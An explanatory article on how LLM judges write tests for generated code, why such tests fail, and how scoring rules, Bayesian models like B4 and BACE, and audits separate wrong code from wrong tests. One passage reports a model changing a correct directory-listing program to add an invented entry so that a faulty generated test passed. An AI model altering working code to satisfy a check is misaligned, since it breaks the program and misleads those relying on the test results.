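# When a judge-written test fails: telling wrong code from a wrong test

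## What a failing test can mean

Language models now write a lot of code, and other language models often grade it. The grading model is called the judge, and the program it grades is the candidate. Developers use judges to pick the best of several attempts at a task, to supply the reward when training a new model, and to score models on benchmarks. Some judges only read the code, while others write tests, run the candidate on them and base the verdict on the results.

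A test case is an input and the output that the program should return for it. The test fails when a candidate program returns something else. The candidate may be wrong, but the test may be wrong too, because the judge wrote it, usually without an answer key.

A small task makes the possibilities easy to check by eye: given a word of one or more lowercase letters, return a letter that occurs in it at least as often as any other. For "banana" the answer is "a". A correct solution in Python is short:

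```python
from collections import Counter

def top_letter(word):
    return Counter(word).most_common(1)[0][0]
```

`Counter` is a ready-made tool that tallies the letters. The opening line, the import, makes it available to the program.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge reads the task and chooses some inputs, say "banana" and "bookkeeper". For each input it works out the expected output, the value that it thinks a correct program would return. It then writes a test harness, the surrounding code and settings that load the candidate, run it and collect its output. Inside the harness sits the assertion, the line that compares the candidate's output with the expected one:

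```python
assert top_letter("banana") == "a"
```

The test passes if the two values match, and Python stops with an error if they differ. The judge reads the results and either gives its verdict or writes and runs new tests. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a session as a growing list, $r_1, c_1, o_1, \dots, r_k, c_k, o_k$, where each $r$ is reasoning in ordinary language, each $c$ is code that the judge wrote, and each $o$ is the result of running that code.

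A judge may have little information to work with. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARBITER, a judge for competitive-programming problems. ARBITER receives the problem statement, one candidate solution, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) in which to build its own tests. It has no access to the official tests or to a trusted solution, and no tool for checking whether an input is legal or an output is acceptable.

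Under those conditions, the judge is most likely to go wrong when predicting the output. Choosing an input mostly takes a careful reading of the task's limits, and much of a harness is routine. But to predict the output, the judge has to solve the task for that input, with no trusted program to check its answer against. The test-writing exercise in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of code, focuses on this step by giving a model the problem statement and an input and requiring it to produce the output.

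In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides that an output is right, and testers have long known that good oracles are hard to find. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. The answer can differ greatly even between assertions that look identical, since one may copy a worked example from the task statement while the other may rest only on the judge's own arithmetic.

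A judge can miscalculate the expected output. Xu and colleagues describe a case where a judge without access to code had to check that a letter contained at least 40 o's. It counted 23 and marked the letter down, but a few lines of Python counted 58. The obvious remedy is to let the judge compute expected outputs by running code. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) does this with two agents, one that designs inputs and one that works out each output in small steps with a Python interpreter. This prevents miscounting but does much less to prevent the judge from misreading the task. If the judge wrongly thinks the task asks for the letter with the longest unbroken run, its code can find that letter correctly and the expected output will still be wrong.

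*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a case for optimism, since writing a test doesn't require a general solution. The judge needs the right answer for only one input, which it can choose. It could choose "aab", where a mistake is unlikely, but a program that looks for the longest run also returns "a" for that input. The paper calls such a test correct but naive, because incomplete code can pass it. The inputs that expose bugs tend to be the ones the judge is more likely to get wrong.

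### Why a test fails

A failing assertion by itself shows only that the candidate's output differs from the expected output, not which of them is wrong. Deng and colleagues make the same point about two programs that behave differently on the same input.

Sometimes a test fails because the code is wrong. Suppose the candidate program returns the letter with the longest unbroken run. In "banana" every run has length one, so the program returns the first letter, "b". The test correctly expects "a", so the program fails.

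For the input "bookkeeper", the judge might miss the last e, count two each of o, k and e, and give "o" as the expected output. The correct program then fails because it returns "e", which appears three times, while the longest-run program returns "o" and passes. *Nexus* (2025), a system for generating expected outputs, treats errors like this one separately from errors in the test's input.

Testing the empty word would be an input error. The judge might test `top_letter("")` and expect an empty answer, but the correct program crashes because it looks up the top entry of an empty tally. The task guarantees at least one letter, so a program may do anything on this input without breaking the specification. Contest organisers guard against such inputs with a validator, a small program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits. Deng and colleagues had experienced programmers write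 a validator for every problem in their benchmark, for use in marking the judge's work, but ARBITER has no access to these validators.

A test can also fail because of a fault in the harness. For example, the judge may copy a correct function into its test file but leave out the import line, so Python reports that `Counter` is not defined. The same error would appear if the candidate itself had left out the import, so someone has to check the original file to tell whether the candidate or the copy is at fault. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) gives real examples from tests meant to reproduce reported bugs. In one, the test runner rejected a command-line option before any test began. In another, the test pointed to a file that did not exist.

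A task may also permit several answers. In "mississippi", the letters i and s both occur four times, and any letter that no other letter outnumbers is a correct answer. The solution above returns "i", while an equally correct program that goes through the alphabet backwards returns "s". If the judge writes `== "i"`, the test rejects the second program even though its answer is correct. The test needs a checker, which is code that accepts any permissible output. Deng and colleagues wrote special checkers for the problems in their benchmark with more than one valid answer. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault in larger software projects, where a check based on an incidental feature of one implementation wrongly flags another that meets the specification just as well.

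The task statement itself can also be at fault. If it had said only "return the most frequent letter", without mentioning ties, it would be hard to blame either the program that returns "s" or the test that expects "i". *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) instructs a classifying agent to separate such failures from those caused by faulty programs or faulty tests. The agent may find that the specification is silent or ambiguous, that it contradicts the trusted program's behaviour, or that the environment broke. Even when the specification is silent, *TestSuiteBench* holds the program responsible if the most natural reading of the text leads to the tested behaviour.

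These causes can occur together. If a program always returns the first letter, it gives "b" for "bookkeeper". If the judge expects "o" and the correct answer is "e", both the program and the test are wrong. A single test can also have two faults. After the judge adds a missing import, the expected output may still be wrong.

### Right and wrong verdicts

Whatever the tests did, the verdict on a candidate ends up in one of four places.

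| | The judge accepts | The judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The program is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The program is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false rejection is a correct program judged wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong program judged correct. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead because papers define them differently. Deng and colleagues use "false positive" for a faulty program that the judge accepts. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026), where the aim is to catch bugs, it means nearly the opposite, a test failure with no real bug behind it.

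Bad expected outputs, illegal inputs, broken harnesses and over-strict assertions all tend to cause false rejections. False acceptance usually happens without an error in any single test, because the judge never tries an input that exposes the bug. So one legal input on which a candidate demonstrably breaks the task's rules is enough to prove it wrong, but no number of passes rules out a failure on the next input.

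Wrong tests can also cause false acceptance. A judge that has the candidate's code may run the longest-run program on "bookkeeper", see "o", and write "o" as the expected output. The test then passes because it records what the program does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) discusses this tendency to capture observed behaviour instead of intended behaviour.

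The table also does not show whether a correct rejection was made for a valid reason. If the judge rejects the first-letter program because of its own bad "bookkeeper" test, the rejection is correct but rests on a false claim about the right answer. This may not matter for a bare accept-or-reject decision, but it matters a good deal when somebody uses the failure to repair the code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a program that lists the contents of a directory, for which a generated test wrongly required the directory's own name to appear in the list. The model changed its working program to add an invented entry with that name, which made the test pass but the program wrong. In another case, the test environment failed to build, and the repair that followed removed the program's import of a database driver. The resulting program failed the benchmark's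 checks for both function and security.

### What the scoring rule does with a wrong test

How much damage one wrong assertion does depends on how the judge turns passes and failures into a score.

The strictest rule accepts a candidate only if every test passes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a reward function of this kind for training models on code. The function runs the test file with a three-second limit and returns 1 if the run ends cleanly and 0 otherwise, including on a timeout, so a candidate gets 0 for a forgotten import just as it does for a wrong algorithm. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) also require every check to pass before they label a program valid, but they vet the test suites first. When they evaluate generated tests, they count a recognised execution error as neither a pass nor a rejection.

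That vetting is essential because an all-must-pass rule is fair to correct programs only if the suite is valid, meaning that every expected output in it is right. On "bookkeeper" the correct program returns "e", so if a test expects "o", the program fails the suite no matter how many other tests it passes.

A more forgiving rule counts the passes. If $B_{j,l}$ is 1 when candidate $j$ passes test $l$ and 0 when it fails, the score over $m$ tests, as Wang and colleagues write it, is

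$$R_j = \sum_{l=1}^{m} B_{j,l}$$

and the candidate with the highest score wins. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) selects programs in the same way. Here are three candidates on two right tests and the wrong one:

| Candidate | "banana" → "a" | "papaya" → "a" | "bookkeeper" → "o" (wrong) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| Longest-run program | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
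| First-letter program | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Under the all-must-pass rule the judge rejects all three. Under the count, the correct program comes out on top in spite of its failure.

The judge may instead compare two candidates and name the better one. If it compares the correct program with the first-letter program, the wrong test has no effect, since both fail it. If it compares the correct program with the longest-run program, the wrong test counts in favor of the longest-run program. The correct program still wins two to one on the strength of the two right tests, but without "papaya" the result would be a tie.

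Wang and colleagues argue that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs. Most tasks have many possible wrong answers, and a faulty program would have to give the same one as the judge. They list three exceptions, which are when too many of the tests are inaccurate, when the task is ambiguous, and when the output is binary. If the only outputs are "yes" and "no", every program that gets an input wrong gives the answer that a wrong test expects. The judge and the program can also make related mistakes. In the "bookkeeper" test, both gave "o" because they mishandled the doubled letters.

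Ranking candidates by how many tests they pass produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong. The errors from wrong tests cancel only if the candidates face the same tests. The score is also unreliable as a grade, since a correct program gets only two out of three when one of the three tests wrongly fails it.

Researchers need evidence beyond the failing test to tell whether the code or the test is wrong, and they have looked for it in several ways. Some build probability models of how far a failure should lower confidence in the code. Others audit a judge's past verdicts and count the false rejections. Those who have a reference solution, a program they trust to be correct, can check the test's expected outputs against it. Without one, they can use differential testing, which runs two or more programs on the same input and looks for different outputs, or check whether the test agrees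 with the output that most candidate programs return. Test validation aims to find bad tests and drop or repair them before they count towards a score. Other researchers ask a judge or a person to investigate the failure, and record how often they correctly identify whether the code or the test is wrong.

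## Probability models: how much a failure says about the code

A failing test ought to lower confidence in the code, but the right amount depends on how often the programs and the tests are correct in the first place. A simple model needs four rates:

- $p$, the share of candidates that are correct
- $a$, the chance that a test's expected output is right
- $d$, the chance that a right test exposes a wrong program
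- $m$, the chance that a wrong program returns exactly what a wrong test expects

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate programs for the `top_letter` task are correct, that each program is run on one test, and that 90% of the tests have the right expected output. Correct programs pass the right tests and fail the wrong ones, so 90 of the 900 fail. Of the 100 wrong programs, 90 get a right test, and if right tests expose half of them, 45 fail. The other 10 get a wrong test, and they all fail if none of their outputs matches the test's wrong expected output. In total, 145 programs fail, and 90 of them, about 62%, are correct.

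On a harder task, perhaps only 300 of the 1,000 candidates are correct. With equally good tests, 30 of those correct programs fail. Among the 700 wrong programs, 315 fail a right test and 70 fail a wrong one. Of the 415 failures, 30, or about 7%, come from correct programs.

The same count with letters in place of numbers gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)\,\big[\,ad+(1-a)(1-m)\,\big]}$$

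The numerator is the probability that a candidate is correct and fails. The denominator adds the probability that a candidate is wrong and fails, either because a right test exposes it or because its output does not match a wrong test. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) applies this rule in a system that evolves programs and tests together. It also allows a correct program to pass a wrong test, and setting the probability of that to zero gives the formula above.

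### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The tests in the two examples are equally good, but the share of programs that are wrong differs. When nearly every candidate is correct, bad tests cause most of the failures.

With these rates, a correct program fails 10% of the time and a wrong one 55% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the code is correct by 5.5. The odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.6:1 on the easy task, and from 3:7 to about 1:13 on the hard task. After a failure, the code is still more likely right than wrong only if more than about 85% of candidates were correct to begin with.

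Some failures involve both a wrong program and a wrong test, so more failures have a wrong test than have a correct program. On the easy task, the test is wrong in 100 of the 145 failures (69%). On the hard task, it is wrong in 100 of 415 (24%), although only 7% of the failing programs are correct.

The contrast between easy and hard tasks depends on $a$ being the same for both, but a judge may well write worse tests for harder tasks. Suppose the judge's expected outputs are right 99% of the time on the easy task and 60% of the time on the hard one, with $d$ and $m$ as before. Then a failing program is correct about 15% of the time on the easy task and about 20% of the time on the hard one, which reverses the order. Using the formula on real failures therefore requires an estimate of $a$ for the kind of task at hand.

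Such estimates vary a lot, and not always with how hard the code is to write. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-235B on several sets of Python problems. On puzzles from the site LeetCode, a program picked at random was correct 19% of the time, yet the generated tests had a precision of 74%. On BigCodeBenchHard, whose tasks call on many external libraries, a random program was correct 27% of the time and the tests had a precision of 41%. Menet and colleagues explain precision only as "positive predictive value", so it is a rough stand-in for $a$. The LeetCode problems usually come with worked examples, which may help the model more with the tests than with the code.

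When a weak model writes the programs and tests, a failure can be almost no evidence that the code is wrong. *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) bases the default rates for its simulations on programs and tests that an older model, CodeGen, wrote for a standard benchmark. In the notation used here, the rates are $p=0.2$, $a=0.3$, $d=0.6$ and $m=0.1$. With these rates, the formula shows that a failure lowers the chance that a program is correct from 20% to about 18%. The drop is small because seven tests in ten are wrong, so correct and wrong programs fail at nearly the same rate.

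### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that each input has one right answer, that the input is legal, and that the harness works. If any of these assumptions is false, a correct program can fail for reasons other than a wrong expected output. If the harness breaks on 5% of runs, regardless of the program, the 62% on the easy task rises to about 70%. A correct program can also fail on "mississippi" even though the expected output is one of the right answers. The model doesn't include a rate for such failures, so it would overstate the evidence against the code.

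The meaning of the rate $d$ depends on whether the test's expected output is right. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. An input triggers a fault when the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's, and a test detects the fault when the faulty program's output also differs from the test's expected output. Triggering and detecting coincide when the expected output is right, so $d$ is then the chance that the judge picked a triggering input. But a buggy program can fail a wrong test while returning the right answer. Some of the ten wrong programs that failed wrong tests on the easy task may have done this, and their failures would be useless for finding the bug.

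### Ten tests instead of one

If each of ten independent tests has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. For all ten to be right 90% of the time, each test would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Under the all-must-pass rule, ten such tests therefore reject 65% of correct programs. On the easy task, they reject 586 of the 900 correct programs and practically all of the 100 wrong ones. About 85% of the rejected programs are correct, compared with 62% after a single failed test. On the hard task, the share of rejected programs that are correct rises from 7% to 22%. Adding tests under this rule makes a rejection weaker evidence that the code is wrong and an acceptance stronger evidence that it is correct.

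Silva and Perera report a loss that fits this pattern. AgentCoder, an earlier system that repairs code until it passes generated tests, solved 52.1% of recent programming problems with the model GPT-OSS-120b. The same model solved 57.5% when asked directly for a solution. They attribute the loss to faulty tests that led AgentCoder to break correct programs, but the overall scores alone can't confirm that cause.

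The full record of passes and failures holds more information than the strict rule uses. With $a=0.9$, $d=0.5$ and $m=0$, each pass doubles the odds that the program is correct, and each failure divides them by 5.5. Nine passes and one failure therefore multiply the odds by about 93. On the hard task, this would raise the chance that the program is correct from 30% to 98%, so it would be sensible to conclude that the one failing test is wrong.

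That conclusion is only safe if the ten tests are alike, and they usually are not. Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 generated tests and found two clusters of failure rates, one for tests that most programs passed and one for tests that most programs failed. Passing nine tests that almost any program would pass is weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose nine easy tests are each right 98% of the time but expose only 5% of wrong programs, while the tenth is right 70% of the time and exposes 90%. A program that passes the nine and fails the tenth still scores nine out of ten, but its chance of being correct falls from 30% to 18%.

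### When counting passes works

A judge that ranks candidates by the number of tests they pass does not need every test to be right. It needs correct programs to pass more often than wrong ones. A correct program passes a test with chance $a$. A wrong program passes when a right test misses its bug or when it matches a wrong test, which has chance $a(1-d)+(1-a)m$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the correct program's average lead per test:

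$$ad-(1-a)m$$

If the lead is positive, it grows in proportion to the number of tests, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so more tests help separate right from wrong code. If $ad$ is smaller than $(1-a)m$, more tests push the wrong program further ahead. Wang and colleagues train the test writer in their system CURE to widen this lead.

When wrong programs never match wrong tests, $m$ is zero and even a poor test writer is good enough, given enough tests. Yes-or-no tasks need a better test writer, because two wrong answers to the same input always match. Suppose that only 40% of expected outputs are right and that a wrong program answers half of all inputs wrongly, which makes $m$ 0.5. Out of 100 tests, a correct program passes about 40 and the wrong one passes about 50.

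A wrong program can only match a wrong test by giving a wrong answer. So if wrong programs make mistakes equally often on the inputs the judge gets right and the inputs it gets wrong, $m$ cannot exceed $d$, and having more than half the tests right is enough. The margin shrinks when the judge and the program get the same tricky inputs wrong.

The sign of the lead also determines how to read a single failure. If the lead is negative, correct programs fail more often than wrong ones, so a failure should raise confidence in the code. Silva and Perera build this reversal into BACE as a "credibility threshold". With the error rates they chose for generated tests, a failure counts against a program only if BACE gives the test more than about a 16% chance of being correct. Generated tests start at 20%, so a failure at first lowers a program's chance of being correct only from 20% to about 19%, even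 before the system's optional damping. Passing a worked example from the task statement, which BACE treats as certain to be right, raises that chance to 56%, and failing one reduces it to zero. Silva and Perera chose the error rates by checking which values made the system converge, rather than by measuring them.

A positive lead also does not guarantee that the top-scoring program is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that for a fixed set of tests, the accuracy of choosing by pass count falls towards zero as the number of wrong candidates grows. Each extra wrong program has some chance of matching the correct one's score by luck, so with enough of them, at least one will match it.

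### B4 and the full table of results

Two candidates with the same number of passes may have passed quite different tests, and a pass count ignores this. B4 works from the whole table of passes and failures. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with four programs that should add two numbers and five tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
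| Program 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Program 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
| Program 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 |

Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and tests 4 and 5 are wrong. Counting passes selects program 3.

B4 compares guesses about which programs and which tests are right. If every input has one right answer, a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. So guessing that programs 1 and 2 are correct also means guessing that tests 1 to 3, which they pass, are right and that tests 4 and 5, which they fail, are wrong. Under this guess, the other two programs are wrong, and they pass right tests in 3 of 6 cases and wrong tests in 3 of 4.

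Bayes' rule scores a guess by multiplying how probable it was beforehand by how probable it makes the observed table. For $N$ programs and $T$ tests, let $n_x$ be the number of programs and $n_y$ the number of tests that the guess treats as right. Let $n_1$ be the number of times a supposedly wrong program passes a supposedly right test, out of $N_1$ such pairs, and let $n_0$ and $N_0$ be the same counts for supposedly wrong tests. With known rates, the score is proportional to

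$$p^{n_x}(1-p)^{N-n_x}\;a^{n_y}(1-a)^{T-n_y}\;(1-d)^{n_1}d^{\,N_1-n_1}\;m^{n_0}(1-m)^{N_0-n_0}$$

Nobody knows the four rates for a new problem, so the ideal method would average this expression over all their possible values, weighted by how likely those values are. Nobody knows those weights either. B4 replaces them with Beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The average then becomes a product of four Beta functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly:

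$$B(n_x+\alpha,\,N-n_x+1)\;B(n_y+\alpha,\,T-n_y+1)\;B(n_1+1,\,N_1-n_1+1)\;B(n_0+1,\,N_0-n_0+\beta)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=10$, the guess that programs 1 and 2 are correct scores $1.20\times10^{-12}$. The guess that program 3 is correct scores about a tenth of that, and the guess that program 4 is correct scores about a thousandth. Trying every combination of right and wrong programs and tests would take $2^9 = 512$ guesses. B4 tries only three, because it treats programs with identical results as either all correct or all wrong.

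A large $\beta$ expresses the prior belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, and a large $\alpha$ expresses the belief that most programs and tests are right. B4 treats all values as equally likely for the chance that a wrong program passes a right test. Chen and colleagues checked the two beliefs about wrong programs against output from five models on the HumanEval benchmark. For most problems, $m$, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test, was close to zero, while the chance of passing a right test was spread fairly evenly. The belief that most programs and tests are right comes from CodeT, an earlier method that scores a group of identically behaving programs by its size times the number of tests it passes.

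The values used in the main experiments are extreme. With $\alpha=1000$, the expected share of correct programs under B4 is about 99.9%, even on problems that Chen and colleagues selected because fewer than half of the programs were correct. With $\beta$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$, the expected value of $m$ is at most about one in 10,000, whereas Chen and colleagues set it to one in ten in their simulations. These values may rank programs well, but the resulting scores can't be trusted as probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on B4's error, but that limit depends on how far the assumed distributions are from the true ones.

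In the experiments, each model wrote 100 programs and 100 tests per problem, or 50 of each for the APPS benchmark. Chen and colleagues left out problems where all or none of the programs were correct, since no selection method could make a difference there. On the remaining problems, B4 picked correct programs 6.1% to 7.5% more often than CodeT in relative terms, depending on the settings. Where fewer than half of the programs were correct, the average gain was 10.1% to 12.0%.

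B4's headline gain of 50% over CodeT comes from the hardest group, competition problems from APPS, with programs and tests from a single model, Codex. Random choice succeeded 7.0% of the time, CodeT 16.0%, and B4 24.0% in its two best settings, so the absolute gain over CodeT was eight percentage points. On the hard HumanEval problems with Codex, one of B4's settings did worse than CodeT, scoring 52.9% against 54.6%.

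A later comparison gives less reason to prefer B4 to a simple count. Menet and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write ten programs and ten test suites per problem and compared B4 with choosing the program that passed the largest average share of each suite:

| Benchmark | B4 | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| LeetCode | 25.2% | 25.1% |
| Quantum programming (Qiskit) | 60.6% | 63.2% |

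Menet and colleagues argue that methods like B4 waste information because they group only programs with identical results and treat two programs that differ on one test as unrelated. The smaller pool probably matters too, since counting passes works worst when there are many wrong candidates. B4 also won with small pools in Chen and colleagues' simulations, but they generated that data from B4's assumptions.

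### How many tests are enough

The lead per test also gives an estimate of how many tests a judge needs. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive such an estimate in *CVeDRL* for a small model they trained to write unit tests. They assume, pessimistically, that wrong programs always pass wrong tests, so $m=1$. They replace $d$ with the branch coverage $c$, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests execute. The lead per test is then $a(1+c)-1$, which is positive only if $a$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$.

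The next step is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value. It shows that after $T$ tests, a given wrong program ties with or beats a correct one with a chance of at most $e^{-T(a(1+c)-1)^2/2}$. Among $N$ candidates about $(1-p)N$ are wrong, and adding up their chances limits the risk that any of them comes out on top. To pick a correct program with probability $s$, it is therefore enough to have

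$$T\;\geq\;\frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{(1-p)N}{1-s}\right)}{\big(a(1+c)-1\big)^2}$$

One intermediate line in the paper's appendix has a different factor under a square root, but the final bound agrees with these steps.

Shi and colleagues give an example with 100 candidates on the benchmark HumanEval+, where coverage is 96% and the goal is to raise the success rate from 82.57% to 87.05%. In this example, fairly small gains in accuracy $a$ save many tests. They calculate that reaching the goal takes 71 tests when $a$ is 0.70, 30 when it is 0.80 and 21 when it is 0.85, though their formula gives 22 for the last.

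The result depends heavily on using coverage in place of $d$. Executing a faulty line does not mean that the output will be wrong. The longest-run program can go through all its branches on "abb" and still return the right letter. The table keeps Shi and colleagues' other numbers and changes only the assumptions about wrong programs:

| Assumption | $a=0.70$ | $a=0.80$ | $a=0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
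| Right tests expose 96%; wrong programs always pass wrong tests | 71 | 30 | 22 |
| Right tests expose 50%; wrong programs always pass wrong tests | 3,922 | 245 | 130 |
| Right tests expose 50%; wrong programs never pass wrong tests | 80 | 61 | 54 |

Other work gives good reason to doubt coverage as a substitute. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated moderately, and sometimes strongly, with bug detection when a model wrote its tests from bug-free code. The relationship did not hold for tests written from buggy code, which a judge is often given. Coverage also doesn't reveal wrong expected outputs. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) counted 623 failures caused by wrong expected outputs among 14,320 results for generated tests. Coverage tools can still count the code a test ran before its assertion failed.

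The bound also assumes that at least one candidate is correct. If none is, no number of tests can help. The bound gives a sufficient number of tests, so fewer may be enough. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, their model's results levelled off at about ten tests.

### When errors are shared

These calculations treat mistakes as independent, but in practice one misreading of the task can spoil every test a judge writes. Suppose a judge misreads 10% of tasks, getting every expected output wrong on those and every one right on the rest. Each test is still right 90% of the time, and a ten-test suite is now valid 90% of the time instead of 35%. But using ten tests no longer gives any protection against the judge's mistake. If a wrong program's bug also shows up on either all ten inputs or none, ten failures carry as much information as one. On the easy task, a program that fails all ten tests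 is then still correct 62% of the time, whereas under independence it would almost certainly be wrong.

Programs can also share mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two wrong programs with similar structure may pass and fail the same tests, and that a misread task can lead wrong programs and wrong tests to agree. Both effects favour a wrong group of programs in B4. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often either happens.

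When a judge takes its expected outputs from the candidate's behaviour, the accuracy of its tests depends on whether the code is correct, which the formula does not allow. In an example from the coverage study, a model asserted the wrong result when given buggy code and the right one when given the bug-free version. Suppose expected outputs are right 98% of the time for correct programs but only 60% of the time for wrong ones, and that wrong programs pass 80% of the wrong tests. On the easy task, a failing program is then correct 32% of the time instead of 62%. A failure is stronger evidence against the code because such a judge seldom contradicts correct code, but a pass is weaker evidence for it. This matters for CVeDRL's bound, because Shi and colleagues' model is given the candidate when it writes tests.

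Menet and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much shared misreadings can matter. They had Qwen3-235B revise its programs over ten rounds, using feedback from either its own tests or the benchmark's trusted tests. On LeetCode, both kinds of feedback led to a success rate of about 72%. On BigCodeBenchHard, the model reached 64% with the trusted tests but only 33% with its own, no better than its initial rate. Menet and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to ambiguous task descriptions, which running more of the model's own tests cannot clear up. The low precision of the model's tests on that benchmark, 41%, probably contributed too. When they added descriptions of the expected behaviour, including examples, to the quantum programming tasks, the gain from the model's own feedback rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

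Worked examples help because they do not depend on the judge's reading of the task. BACE uses them as fixed reference points and raises a generated test's credibility when programs that pass the examples also pass the test. A wrong program and a wrong test can still raise each other's credibility, but only if the program passes the examples. On 37 hard problems, evolving programs with the examples alone solved 41.4%, adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and the full system reached 49.6%. The results varied by four to eight points over three runs, so the first gain could be due to chance. The full system also writes new tests as it runs, so the second gain does not show how much the probability model contributed.

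## Audits: how often a wrong test rejects correct code

An audit measures how often model-written tests fail correct programs. The auditor collects programs that have passed an independent set of tests, which gives good reason to trust them, and runs the model-written tests on each one. Running a reference solution on the same tests helps explain the failures. If the reference also fails a test, the program is probably not at fault.

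### Right outputs and valid suites

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind B4) audited four models from 2024. For each problem, each model wrote one program and ten tests based on the problem statement. The simpler problems were short Python tasks from two benchmarks, 164 from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP.

To check a test's input, Chen and colleagues put the benchmark's conditions for a legal input at the top of the function and ran the function on that input. To check the expected output, they ran the benchmark's reference solution on the same input. Between 91% and 98% of the inputs were legal, depending on the model and the benchmark, and between 77% and 90% of the expected outputs were right. But only 44% to 59% of the ten-test suites were valid.

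If mistakes were independent, the share of valid suites would be the accuracy of a single output raised to the tenth power. The table compares that prediction with what the audit found:

| Model | HumanEval: outputs right | Suites valid | Predicted | MBPP: outputs right | Suites valid | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 59.1% | 34% | 85.6% | 58.7% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 56.7% | 32% | 87.4% | 58.5% | 26% |
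| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.7% | 49.4% | 19% | 82.1% | 51.9% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.8% | 44.5% | 19% | 77.3% | 44.4% | 8% |

The true share of valid suites was 1.7 to 5.8 times the predicted share. Illegal inputs may have left some suites with fewer than ten outputs to check, but that explains very little of the gap. For Qwen on MBPP, accounting for these smaller suites would raise the prediction from about 8% to 9%.

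Wrong outputs therefore cluster in some of the suites. On HumanEval, 59% of GPT-4o's suites were entirely right, roughly halfway between the 34% expected if mistakes were independent and the 90% expected if every suite were either entirely right or entirely wrong. Suites with any wrong output averaged between 2.5 and 4.1 wrong ones out of ten, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 if mistakes were independent.

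These figures don't show why the mistakes cluster. Some problems may be harder, so each output is separately more likely to be wrong. Or the model may misread a problem once and repeat the same error in several tests.

Clustering makes a partial score harder to interpret. A correct program can easily fail three out of ten tests in a bad suite, which makes the program look suspicious.

### How many rejected programs were correct

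Chen and colleagues also ran each model's program on that model's own ten tests and rejected the program if any test failed. They compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' trusted tests. For this part they added 450 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, published between September 2023 and September 2024.

They report the results as percentages, which convert into whole numbers of programs. Each cell below gives the number of correct programs among those that the model's own tests rejected:

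| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 of 71 (77%) | 94 of 152 (62%) | 146 of 379 (39%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 of 76 (82%) | 92 of 149 (62%) | 181 of 376 (48%) |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 61 of 98 (62%) | 107 of 191 (56%) | 110 of 418 (26%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 76 of 98 (78%) | 136 of 225 (60%) | 136 of 420 (32%) |

Most of the rejected programs were correct on the two simpler benchmarks, but most were wrong on LiveCodeBench. Chen and colleagues write the opposite about LiveCodeBench in their text, but their figure shows more rejections of wrong programs than of correct ones for all four models. Their explanation also fits the figure. They say models write more wrong programs on harder problems, so a rejection is more often correct.

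The LiveCodeBench problems come in three levels of difficulty. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Level | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs rejected | Share of rejections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 142 (63%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 87% |
| Medium | 49 of 58 (84%) | 113 of 117 (97%) | 30% |
| Hard | 7 of 7 (100%) | 106 of 109 (97%) | 6% |

As the problems got harder, the share of rejections that were false fell from 87% to 6%. The tests got worse, which by itself would have raised that share, but the number of wrong programs grew enough to outweigh this.

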